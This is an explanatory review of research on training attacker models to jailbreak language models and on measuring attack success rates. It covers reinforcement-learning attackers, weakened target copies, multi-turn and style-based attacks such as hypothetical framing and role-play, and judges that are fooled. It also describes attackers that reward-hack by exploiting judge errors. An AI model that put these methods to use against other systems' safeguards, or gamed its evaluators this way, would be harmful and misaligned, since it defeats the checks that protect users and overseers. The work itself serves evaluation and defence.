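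A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the attacker's token probabilities. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used a common setting, under which the objective stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. If a token in a successful attack had a probability of 10% before the update, the objective gives no further reward for raising it above 12%.

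### When almost every attack fails

If all four attempts in a group fail, each gets an advantage of zero, and the attacker learns nothing from the four queries, even if one attempt was much closer to working than the others. This is the central difficulty in training an attacker against a well-defended target, because the better the target is at refusing, the less often the attacker gets anything to learn from. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 96% of groups of four and 85% of groups of 16 contain no successes.

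Tava measured this over three training runs, with 16 attacks on each of 96 goals per update. At the start, about 4% of attacks worked and 39% of the groups were useful, meaning they contained both successes and failures. By the end, 40% of attacks worked and 89% of the groups were useful. Training therefore speeds up once attacks begin to succeed, and an attacker that never reaches that point will have a success rate near zero, the same result a very safe target would produce.

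One remedy is a graded reward, which gives partial credit for partial success. Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained an attacker this way against the guardrails of a financial-services system (*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, 2026). A judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance with the bank's rules, and the attacker's reward is one minus that score. The attacker might receive 0.3 for a reply that engages with a forbidden request before declining, and 0 for a flat refusal.

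Graded rewards create a new problem in GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so rewards of 0.3, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, and so do rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, even though the 0.01 is probably noise in the judge. Liu, Kemik and colleagues fix this by adding 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing. The best attack in the group then gets an advantage of 1.41 for a full success, 0.98 for a reward of 0.3, and only 0.07 for a reward of 0.01.

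Targets with an input filter need another kind of partial credit. An attack can fail because the filter blocks it before the model sees it, or because it gets through and the model refuses. If both outcomes earned zero, the reward would not reflect the attacker's progress against the filter, so Liu, Kemik and colleagues allow an intermediate reward for getting past it.

A warm start is training that raises the attacker's success rate before reinforcement learning begins. Perez and colleagues, for example, first trained their attacker to imitate the successful questions that the untrained model had written. The starting model also must not refuse to write attacks. Beutel and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training, and the bank's team used a version of an open OpenAI model that someone had modified so that it no longer refused requests.

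In a curriculum, the attacker starts with easier tasks. Liu, Kemik and colleagues begin with detailed goals that give the attacker a lot of guidance, and add vaguer ones as it succeeds more often.

Researchers can also make the target easier to attack. In *AUTO-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to write general strategies, which a second model then applied to particular requests. They fine-tuned a copy of the target on harmful answers to weaken its safety training, and sent each attack to both models. An attack earns a reward of 0 if it fails on the weakened copy, 1 if it works only on the copy, and 2 if it works on both. The attacker can therefore learn from attacks that fail against the real target.

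The copy has to be weak enough to give useful feedback but still similar to the target. Liu, Zhou and colleagues made a series of copies, each with more harmful training than the last. An attack that works on one copy should also work on all the weaker ones. When many attacks broke this pattern, the researchers took it as a sign that the training had damaged more than the model's safety, and they used the last copy before that point.

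Each attacker's best 100 strategies were tested on new requests. Against Google's small Gemma 2 2B, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded on 6% of attempts. Adding the weakened copy raised this to 25%, and it reached 48% when the method also stopped early whenever a strategy repeated an old one or changed the meaning of the request. The gains were much smaller on other targets. Against Llama 3 8B, the success rate was about 15% with or without either addition. Against R2D2, the model trained to refuse GCG suffixes, the full method reached 12%, while an untrained attacker with four examples in its prompt reached 27%.

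### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Mode collapse follows from the objective. Without the penalty, only the average reward counts, so an attacker that writes one perfect attack a thousand times scores the same as one that writes a thousand different perfect attacks. If one attack works slightly more often than the rest, the attacker scores best by writing only that one.

The penalty softens this. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the formula for the attacker that would maximise the full objective:

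*π*(*x*) is proportional to *π*ref(*x*) × exp(*R*(*x*)/*β*)

where *R*(*x*) is the average reward for attack *x*. Take two attacks that were equally likely at the start, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0.8. With *β* at 0.1, the ideal attacker writes the better one exp(2), or about 7 times, as often. With *β* at 0.02, the ratio is exp(10), or about 22,000. A small penalty therefore allows a minor difference in reward to wipe out an attack that works 80% of the time.

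According to the formula, two equally good attacks should keep their original proportions. Real training doesn't achieve this because the attacker learns only from the attacks it happens to write. If it finds a good one early, it writes more attacks like it, gets more reward for them, and has fewer chances to find anything else.

In Tava's three runs, the attacks on any one goal became 37% to 39% more alike, as measured by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Part of this change came from the attacks getting longer. The success rate of the first attack on each goal rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successful attacks to 63%.

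A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), examined why the attacks became less varied. At the first update, the successful attacks were already more alike than the attacks as a whole. New attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure. A reward for success alone would therefore push the attacker towards attacks like its earlier successes at every update. Late in the main run, over 80% of all attacks began with the same four words. Halving the attacker's learning rate delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. Tava ran each version only once and did not test a different reward, so the evidence that the reward caused the loss is circumstantial.

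A collapsed attacker with a 100% success rate may have found only one vulnerability. Training the model to refuse that attack would not fix the others.

The simplest remedy is a larger *β*, which keeps the attacker closer to the starting model, whose questions are varied. Perez and colleagues found that a stronger penalty produced questions that were about as varied as those written by paid human adversaries and about as good at drawing offensive replies. But Hong and colleagues found that raising *β* makes attacks succeed much less often, since the starting model may be bad at attacking.

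### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues encourage the attacker to try new things by adding one bonus for randomness and two for novelty to its reward. One novelty bonus is higher when an attack shares few word sequences with earlier attacks, and the other when its embedding is far from theirs. The attacker gets a smaller novelty bonus each time it repeats an attack, so it has to keep finding new ones.

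They tested this on small models, with a hate-speech classifier as the judge. In one test, the attacker added a few words to film reviews to make GPT-2 continue them offensively. The bonuses made these attacks much more varied without lowering the success rate. Against models trained to follow instructions, the bonuses raised both variety and success, because exploring more helped the attacker find better attacks.

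An attacker can earn a novelty bonus by making only superficial changes. Beutel and colleagues, who used Hong's method as a baseline, judged that its attacks looked fairly uniform, even though they scored higher on variety than those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An attacker can also raise its novelty score by adding irrelevant text, so Beutel and colleagues penalise long attacks.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

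Another approach changes what the attacker aims for. In a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, training aims to make the probability of each attack proportional to its value. An attack worth twice as much should appear twice as often, and the weaker one should still appear. Yun and colleagues describe an earlier attacker of this kind, which minimises

(log *π*(*x*) + log *Z* − log *V*(*x*))²

for each attack *x*. *V*(*x*) is the right-hand side of the formula for the ideal attacker above, and *Z* is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The loss is zero when the attacker writes *x* exactly as often as it should. It can be calculated for any attack, including old ones, so the attacker can keep practising on successes from much earlier in training.

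With this method, the attacker must still find an attack before it can give that attack the right probability. Yun and colleagues found that the attacker tended to stay with easy attacks. They give three sample prompts from a GFlowNet attacker, all asking in different words how to find out where someone lives.

### Separate goals and several attempts

Beutel and colleagues split the job into two steps. First, a prompted language model writes a long list of varied goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge. The prompted model is used only for generating varied ideas, which it does well. The attacker then learns to achieve whichever goal it receives. It also gets a higher reward if its attack stays close to an example written for that goal, which makes it harder to use one attack for every goal.

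Attacks with different goals can still share a style, such as that of a satirical article. In the full method, the attacker therefore makes five attempts in a row at each goal. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and it receives a higher reward for an attempt that differs from them. To compare styles, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each attack's embedding that reflects the goal and measure the distance between what remains.

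The attacker's reward is the product of its success and novelty scores, not their sum. Suppose one attack scores 0.95 for success and 0.1 for novelty, and another scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores would favour the first, more repetitive attack by 1.05 to 1.00, while multiplying them favours the second by 0.25 to 0.095.

In their jailbreak test, attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 attacked GPT-4 Turbo. Higher variety scores mean that the attacks were less alike.

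| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Among the methods with separate goals, those with more variety in style were less successful. Results also varied a lot between runs, especially with the novelty bonus, where the standard deviation was 42 percentage points.

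These success rates come from a general moderation model, which only checks whether a reply is unsafe. The target did what the particular goal asked 15% of the time for the version with one attempt and 3% of the time for each of the two versions with several. During training, half of the success reward came from the moderation model and half from the goal's own question, and the attackers mostly learned to elicit replies that the moderation model would flag. As a result, the attacks on GPT-4 Turbo were more varied than before but rarely covered the long list of goals. In prompt injection, the goal's question was the only test of success, so this conflict did not arise. The methods with separate goals succeeded there 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the prompted attacker.

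### Retraining the target

Active Attacks, the method of Yun and colleagues, trains the target at regular intervals to refuse every successful attack found so far, then resets the attacker to its starting weights and trains it again. Because the target now refuses the easy attacks, they no longer earn a reward, and the attacker has to find harder ones. Yun and colleagues collect all the successful attacks and use them at the end to train a fresh copy of the target.

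Active Attacks was compared with the GFlowNet attacker without retraining on four small open models. One copy of a target was trained to refuse the GFlowNet's attacks, and another to refuse those from Active Attacks. Active Attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the first copy, while the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the second. The extra training increased computation by only 6%.

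Tava's experiments suggest that retraining the target is not enough by itself to keep the attacks varied. In the main run, Tava trained the target to refuse successful attacks after every second attacker update, but the attacks still became more alike. When Tava left the target unchanged, this happened sooner, but the attacks ended up about equally alike. Tava never reset the attacker's weights, and each round of target training was very short, so the reset in Active Attacks may matter as much as the retraining.

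Only someone with access to the target's weights can retrain it. The later rounds also attack the retrained model, which nobody uses, so the developer still has to check whether those attacks work on the original.

### Attacks over several turns

A multi-turn attacker can begin with a harmless question and work up to the prohibited one. This makes the reward even sparser, because the attacker may send five messages before it gets any feedback on whether they helped.

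*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) describes DialTree, a method for training an attacker. At each turn, the attacker reads the goal and the conversation so far, plans its next move in writing, and sends a message. The target sees only the messages. The reward for a conversation is 1 if a safety classifier flags any of the target's replies as harmful, and 0 otherwise.

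In DialTree, the attacker writes four possible messages at every turn and continues the conversation from each, whereas ordinary GRPO would run a group of separate conversations from start to finish. Comparing two branches that begin the same way but end differently makes it clearer which message changed the outcome. Five turns with four choices each would produce 1,024 conversations, so the program drops messages in the wrong format and conversations that have strayed from the goal, then randomly discards some of the rest to limit their number.

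Guo and colleagues first trained the attacker on 397 example conversations, then used reinforcement learning to train it on 500 goals against a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Without further training, it attacked 12 other models with 200 new requests. It succeeded on 81.5% of the requests on average, 44 percentage points more than the best earlier method. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, it succeeded on 71%. None of the earlier methods they tried exceeded 26% against that model, and PAIR succeeded on only 2.5%.

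Guo and colleagues also removed parts of the method in a smaller version of the experiment. Replacing the tree with separate conversations lowered the success rate by an average of 9.8 points on three targets. Keeping the tree but turning off the checks on format and topic lowered it by about 25 points. The success rate rose as conversations lengthened to five turns but was slightly lower at seven, probably because the reward came too late.

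The training nearly failed because the attacker stopped formatting its output correctly. The attacker had learned from example conversations to mark which part of its output was the plan and which was the message. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs with a missing part rose from almost none to over 70%, a problem that would have made the attacker useless if left unfixed. Most early attacks failed, and each failure made all of that attack's tokens less likely, including the format markers, which had not caused the failure. Guo and colleagues solved the problem by leaving the markers out of the update whenever an attack had a negative advantage.

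### Choosing among trained attackers

Another way to get variety, with less compute, is to train several narrow attackers and learn which to use. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten, one for each style of attack, such as slang, role-play, misspellings or appeals to authority. Each is a small set of extra weights added to the same Mistral model, so adding another style doesn't require retraining the rest.

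When testing a target, Red-Bandit treats the choice of style as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. It has to balance using the style that has worked best so far against trying others. One version adds a bonus to each style's success rate that shrinks as the style gets more tries:

score = success rate + √2 × √(log *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of attacks so far and *n* the number in that style. Suppose that after 20 attacks, slang has worked on 3 of 10 tries and role-play on neither of 2. Slang scores 0.30 + 0.77, or 1.07, and role-play scores 0 + 1.73. The program tries role-play again, because two failures are too few to rule it out. Its eventual preferences also tell the developer which styles a target handles worst.

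This exploration takes queries. On GPT-4o, the version with this formula succeeded on 30% of requests with one try and 93% with ten. Another trained attacker, Atoxia, succeeded on 48% with one try and 82% with ten, so which one does better depends on the query budget. These figures rely on the crude check for stock refusal phrases. On HarmBench, with a classifier as the judge, ten tries succeeded on 66% to 69% of requests to the smallest Llama 2 model, where PAIR succeeded on 7.5%.

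The ten attackers were trained without a target model. They earned reward when a safety model, which read only the attack prompt, classified it as unsafe. This reduces the compute needed for training and keeps the attackers from overfitting to one target. However, a blunt harmful request can earn full reward even though most targets would refuse it. The attackers learn to write harmful requests in different styles, and only the bandit learns which styles work.

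### Attackers that fool the judge

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Here, the attacker does this by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem for the field.

A judge that is accurate enough to measure an attacker may be too inaccurate to train one. Suppose 1% of attacks work, and the judge wrongly marks 2% of the failures as successes. Out of 1,000 attacks, it will reward about 10 real successes and about 20 false ones, so two thirds of the rewards go to attacks that failed. GRPO makes this worse by giving rare successes a large advantage. If a false success is the only rewarded attack in a group of 16, its advantage is 3.87. The attacker then writes more attacks of the same kind, and the judge's errors become more common as training goes on.

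Even mode collapse may be partly caused by the judge. Tava used a single classifier and had no one check its labels, so the attacks that seemed to succeed more often may have been ones that the classifier tended to mislabel as harmful. Guo and colleagues guarded against this by evaluating the trained attacker with GPT-4o, which was not used in its training.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues studied two ways their attacker could earn a false reward. One arises when the target is a detector for personal data. The attacker receives a particular name or phone number and must hide it in a text from the detector. The easiest way to beat the detector is to leave out the name or number, or to change a digit, so the training program gives no reward unless the exact value is present. But a simple text match also rejects legitimate disguises, such as a name written in unusual Unicode letters, so the researchers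 compared three more flexible checkers on 800 texts written by attackers.

Jev, a commercial model that makes decisions instead of writing text, did best. It missed 3% of the values that were present and wrongly reported 2.5% of those that were absent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well, missing 3.5% and wrongly reporting 3%, but it typically took 3.6 seconds per check, compared with 0.18 for Jev. A method that turned the text into an image and read it back missed 19%. On 1,200 texts adapted from a public dataset, Jev and Opus were again nearly equal.

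A judge can also credit the wrong violation. Suppose the attacker's goal is to get a recipe for chocolate cake from a system that should not give one, and the system instead reveals a customer's email address. This is a real failure, but rewarding it does not teach the attacker to get the recipe. Liu, Kemik and colleagues searched their records for cases where Opus seemed to have made this mistake. One of the researchers read 274 such cases and confirmed that the attack had missed its goal in every one. Jev rejected 223 of them (81%).

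Jev was also much stricter overall. On a larger set of past attacks, it agreed with only two thirds of the successes Opus recorded. Some of the rest were probably Opus's errors, but others may have been real successes. Jev would leave those unrewarded, making the reward sparser. Training a small open model called Laya on Opus's verdicts raised its agreement with them from 53% to 92%. Laya may also have learned Opus's mistakes, and Liu, Kemik and colleagues did not test it on the 274 false successes.

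They also count an empty reply or an unreadable verdict as a failure and leave it out of training, because otherwise an attacker might learn to crash the system. They have compared judges only on stored data and have not yet trained an attacker with Jev or Laya as its judge.

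## What an attack success rate measures

A judge's mistakes can distort published success rates as well as the training of attackers, because both rely on its verdicts. The rates also depend on many other choices, such as the list of requests and the number of tries each one gets. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft examined when it makes sense to compare two such rates, and concluded that many published comparisons don't support the claims based on them.

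### What the rate estimates

The argument starts with a hypothetical drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat these figures as estimates of survival in a wider population. Statisticians call the unknown quantity being estimated the estimand. Three-year survival on one drug shouldn't be compared with two-year survival on the other, however large the trial, because they are different estimands.

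For jailbreaks, three things fix the estimand. The success criteria settle which replies count as a successful attack. The goal distribution settles which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. The attack conditions cover the rest, including the attacker's access and budget. Let *s* be an ideal judge that applies the criteria perfectly. With *L*, *τ* and *P* as before, the simplest estimand is

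*α* = the probability that *s*( *L*(*τ(P)*) ; *P* ) = 1, for a request *P* drawn from the goal distribution

A real test has to use stand-ins. A finite list of requests replaces the distribution, and a fallible judge *J* replaces *s*.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival, for example, would fail this requirement. Measurement validity means that each rate measures its estimand. Precise measurement does not guarantee either. A researcher could define an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and count such replies almost perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

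### One try or many

Attack success rates often aren't comparable because studies count tries differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper that introduced the generation exploitation attack, which varies the settings that control how randomly the target picks its words. The paper reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. But GCG got one reply per request, while the new attack got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

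If each try on a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The effect on the overall rate depends on how *p* varies between requests. Suppose every harmful request to model A has a 1% chance of success. With model B, a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance and the rest never succeed. Both models have an average of 1%, but they respond very differently to persistence:

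| Tries per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% |

The top row is relevant to a developer worried about people who ask once and give up, and the bottom row to one worried about a determined attacker with a script. Calculating either row from the other requires knowing how the chances of success are distributed.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much of generation exploitation's success came from the settings and how much from the extra tries. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 replies to each request under each of the 49 settings. The one-try success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

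Greater randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the average single-try success rate, but not over 49 tries. A request that falls from 60% to 50% per try is still almost certain to succeed at least once, while one that rises from zero to 2% has a 63% chance of doing so.

A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave the methods about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to Llama 2 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the comparison had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but simple repetition may do about as well as many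 elaborate attacks. Anyone who reports a best-of-many rate should compare it with repetition (or with Best-of-N) using the same number of tries.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If one template works on half the requests and another works on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second 50%.

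A study can avoid some of this confusion by reporting two figures. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scores several replies to each attack. It calls the average score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. An attack that produces one very harmful reply in ten has high success and low strength.

### Which requests are on the list

An attack success rate can be invalid because complying with the requests would do no harm. The study of 17 methods used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies. Even without an attack, 31% to 52% of them succeeded, depending on the model, and more than 80% did in some categories. One was a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy. Complying with one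 would clearly have violated the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several were only questions about whether the model could do something, so "yes" might count as a successful attack.

Lists of test requests can also be repetitive. AdvBench, a set of 520 requests that a language model wrote, is the most reused dataset among the 76 papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the requests ask for bomb-making instructions. A target with unusually good defences on that one subject would have an attack success rate almost five percentage points lower. Comparisons between kinds of harm are also unreliable, because no one has matched the lists for difficulty. A model may look worse on fraud than on hate speech only because the fraud requests were milder.

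Some requests on a test list may get unsafe replies without any attack. Researchers can correct for this by also running the plain requests and reporting the difference. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 264 requests, eight open models and 11 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%, a "resilience gap" of 7.6 percentage points. Reporting only the 18.7% would have made the attacks look more than twice as effective.

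Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained, or failed to understand the disguised request. The judge may also have made mistakes. A lower rate of unsafe replies under attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

### How a judge's errors distort the rate

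The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, on average,

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Judge errors can make the weaker of two attacks appear stronger. Suppose one attack succeeds on 20% of requests, and the judge recognizes 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes. The observed rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 22%. A second attack succeeds on only 10% of requests, but it makes the target ramble. The judge still recognizes 90% of the successes, but it counts 20% of the rambling failures as successes, so the observed rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 27%.

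Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the rival attack this gives (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. The judge's error rates must be measured on that target's replies to that attack, and its overall accuracy can't replace them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two targets truly succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each target's replies correctly. The observed success rate is 46% for one target and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first and counts more failed attacks on the second as successes.

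Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one of their attacks with two judges. Under a simple set of rules, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

False positives inflate the reported success rate most when an attack gets many tries. Suppose a target never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. With one try per request, the reported success rate will be about 1%. With 100 tries, it will be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

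That calculation assumes the judge's errors are independent. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an attack carried out over long conversations, warns that if a judge misreads one conversation, it will probably misread similar ones, and that error rates may vary with the target and the kind of harm. If the errors cluster on a few requests, the false successes will level off, as the real ones do with model B.

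Confidence intervals account for sampling variation but not for the judge's errors. *REPRO* (2026), which presents an evolutionary attack, adds that the usual interval assumes independent draws with a fixed chance of success, whereas its attack keeps improving each prompt until the judge accepts one.

### From refusal phrases to rubrics

For *JailbreakBench* (2024), three experts labelled 300 replies and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Checking replies for stock refusal phrases, the usual method in early studies, agreed with the experts' majority verdict on only 56% of them.

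Phrase matching is also sensitive to settings unrelated to the attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the maximum length of the target's reply could shift the success rate by up to 30%, probably because a longer reply has more room for a disclaimer that contains one of the phrases.

HarmBench comes with its own judge, a Llama 2 model that Mazeika and colleagues trained on GPT-4's verdicts. On about 600 replies, it agreed with people 93% of the time, compared with 70% for phrase matching and 88% for the GPT-4 judge from PAIR. They also tested it on harmless paragraphs about random subjects. The HarmBench judge classified about 98% of these correctly. Phrase matching managed only about 28%, because it counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

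The HarmBench judge counts a reply as a success if it is a clear attempt to do what the request asked, even if the result doesn't work. For example, malicious code with a bug still counts. Mazeika and colleagues used this rule to measure the model's safeguards separately from its skill.

Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether the reply would help an attacker, so their StrongREJECT judge takes skill into account. A language model decides whether the target refused and rates how specific and convincing the reply is, and the ratings are then put on a scale from 0 to 1:

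score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that is fully convincing but only moderately specific (0.5) scores 0.75. A reply that agrees to help but says nothing useful scores close to 0, although it would count as a success under phrase matching.

To test the judges, five paid workers rated 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks on the same scale. Phrase matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, while the average ratings from HarmBench and StrongREJECT were both within about 0.02 of the workers' average. On GPT-3.5, phrase matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the workers' ranking, so it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher. The correlation was 0.82 for HarmBench and between 0.85 and 0.90 for two versions of StrongREJECT.

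### Judges under attack

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that software can't replace human judges in real red-teaming with as little loss as the best audits of 2024 suggested. Attacks can produce garbled replies unlike any the judge saw in training, new models write in their own ways, and some subjects are harder to judge than others (propaganda, for instance, can be subtler than violence).

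One study ran five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. People labelled 6,642 of the replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, several automated judges were often close to chance. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

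Moving the judge's cutoff didn't help. Schwinn and colleagues measured how often a judge called JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama, it did so 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

Schwinn and colleagues had people label only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, so their sample leaves out the plain refusals that make up most replies and are easy to judge. They show that judges do badly on replies that fooled, or may have fooled, another judge, but not that judges are no better than a coin flip on all the replies in an ordinary test.

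An attack success rate counts the replies that the judge flags as harmful, but by the study's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful. (The study's printed percentages are reversed.) Schwinn and colleagues corrected the rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also found harmful. On one model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N generates thousands of replies, so the judge has thousands of chances to flag a harmless one.

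The correction is rough because it removes false successes without restoring the real ones the judge missed. For the attack above with an observed rate of 27%, precision is one third, so the correction gives 9% rather than the true 10%. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

Other audits are more favourable. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 randomly chosen replies. They agreed with each other on 93% of the replies and with three language-model judges on 89% to 97%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of labelled replies. On the first set, which had 400 replies, JADES did best, agreeing with people on 92%. StrongREJECT agreed with people on 90% and HarmBench on 88%. JADES splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

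The second set had 330 replies and no refusals, so it was closer to the hard cases that Schwinn and colleagues studied. JADES agreed with people on 95% of these replies, a higher share than on the first set. People had marked only 73 of them as successes, so a judge that rejected every reply would have agreed with people on 78%. The JailbreakBench judge agreed on 86%, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. Mu also points out that the teams behind JADES and another of the judges made the two datasets, which may favour those teams' definitions of success.

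The audits therefore disagree partly because they sampled different replies. A judge can be right about 90% of all replies and still be wrong about a third of those it flags, and the error rate among flagged replies matters more when successes are rare. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the HarmBench judge agreed with people on 82% of newer outputs in tests without added defences, and it was still the best judge in the comparison.

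Errors can also make a model look safer than it is. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a system of three judges against 600 human labels, many of them for replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The judges agreed with 89% of the labels and produced few false positives, but they missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11% in cybersecurity. A developer who relied on them would underestimate the biology risk, which is among those that most worry governments.

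Judges can also disagree without making mistakes, because they apply different standards. *What Counts as Attack Success?* ran eight judges on the same replies from two Llama models. For GCG, a human annotator found similar success rates of 4.2% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench judge, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation filter. A researcher could have concluded that either model was safer, depending on the judge.

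The HarmBench judge rejected many fake news stories and reviews that the annotator counted as successes. The moderation filter flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, because it checks the reply without the request. When a language model graded the replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if grades of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% if only 5s did.

Large differences are more reliable. A second attack, which alters the model's internal workings to remove its tendency to refuse, beat GCG by at least 58 percentage points according to all eight judges' scores. A gap of a few points between two models is much less trustworthy, especially if only one judge has measured it.

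Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Judges can also differ widely in strictness. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that the attack success rates reported by two recent judges differed by about 30% on the same attacks for two of its targets. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five judges called between 20% and 67% of the same attempts harmful.

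Judges are more accurate when an attack has to cause an observable event, as many prompt injections do. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) studied attacks on agents and checked its two judges' verdicts against records of the agents' actions. The judges were right in 94% and 98% of the sampled cases. In every error, the judge had counted an attack as successful when the required action had not happened.

### What the rate leaves out

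A success rate gives every success the same weight, so it doesn't measure severity. Mazeika and colleagues found that half of a random sample of AdvBench requests were easy to answer with a web search. A model that complies with these requests adds little to what an attacker could already do.

An attack may also make the answer worse. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, which has no safety training and answers harmful requests anyway, so any drop in the quality of its answers must come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to lower the quality most. The researchers found the same pattern when they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. Encoding a request may get it past a model's safety training but also make the model unable to give useful instructions.

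Most of the 37 jailbreaks scored poorly on StrongREJECT, but this is only partly reassuring because an attacker who could pick the best one for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three ordinary models. A severity score should therefore come with the number of methods the attacker could choose from.

A success rate also doesn't show how many different weaknesses the attacker found. Only 11 of the 76 papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* measured the diversity of attacks. The usual method is to compare the attacks' embeddings, ideally using only the successful ones, because variety among failed attacks doesn't reveal any weaknesses. In their cross-test, Yun and colleagues ran one attacker against a target trained to refuse another attacker's successful attacks, which comes closer to measuring what a developer needs to know.

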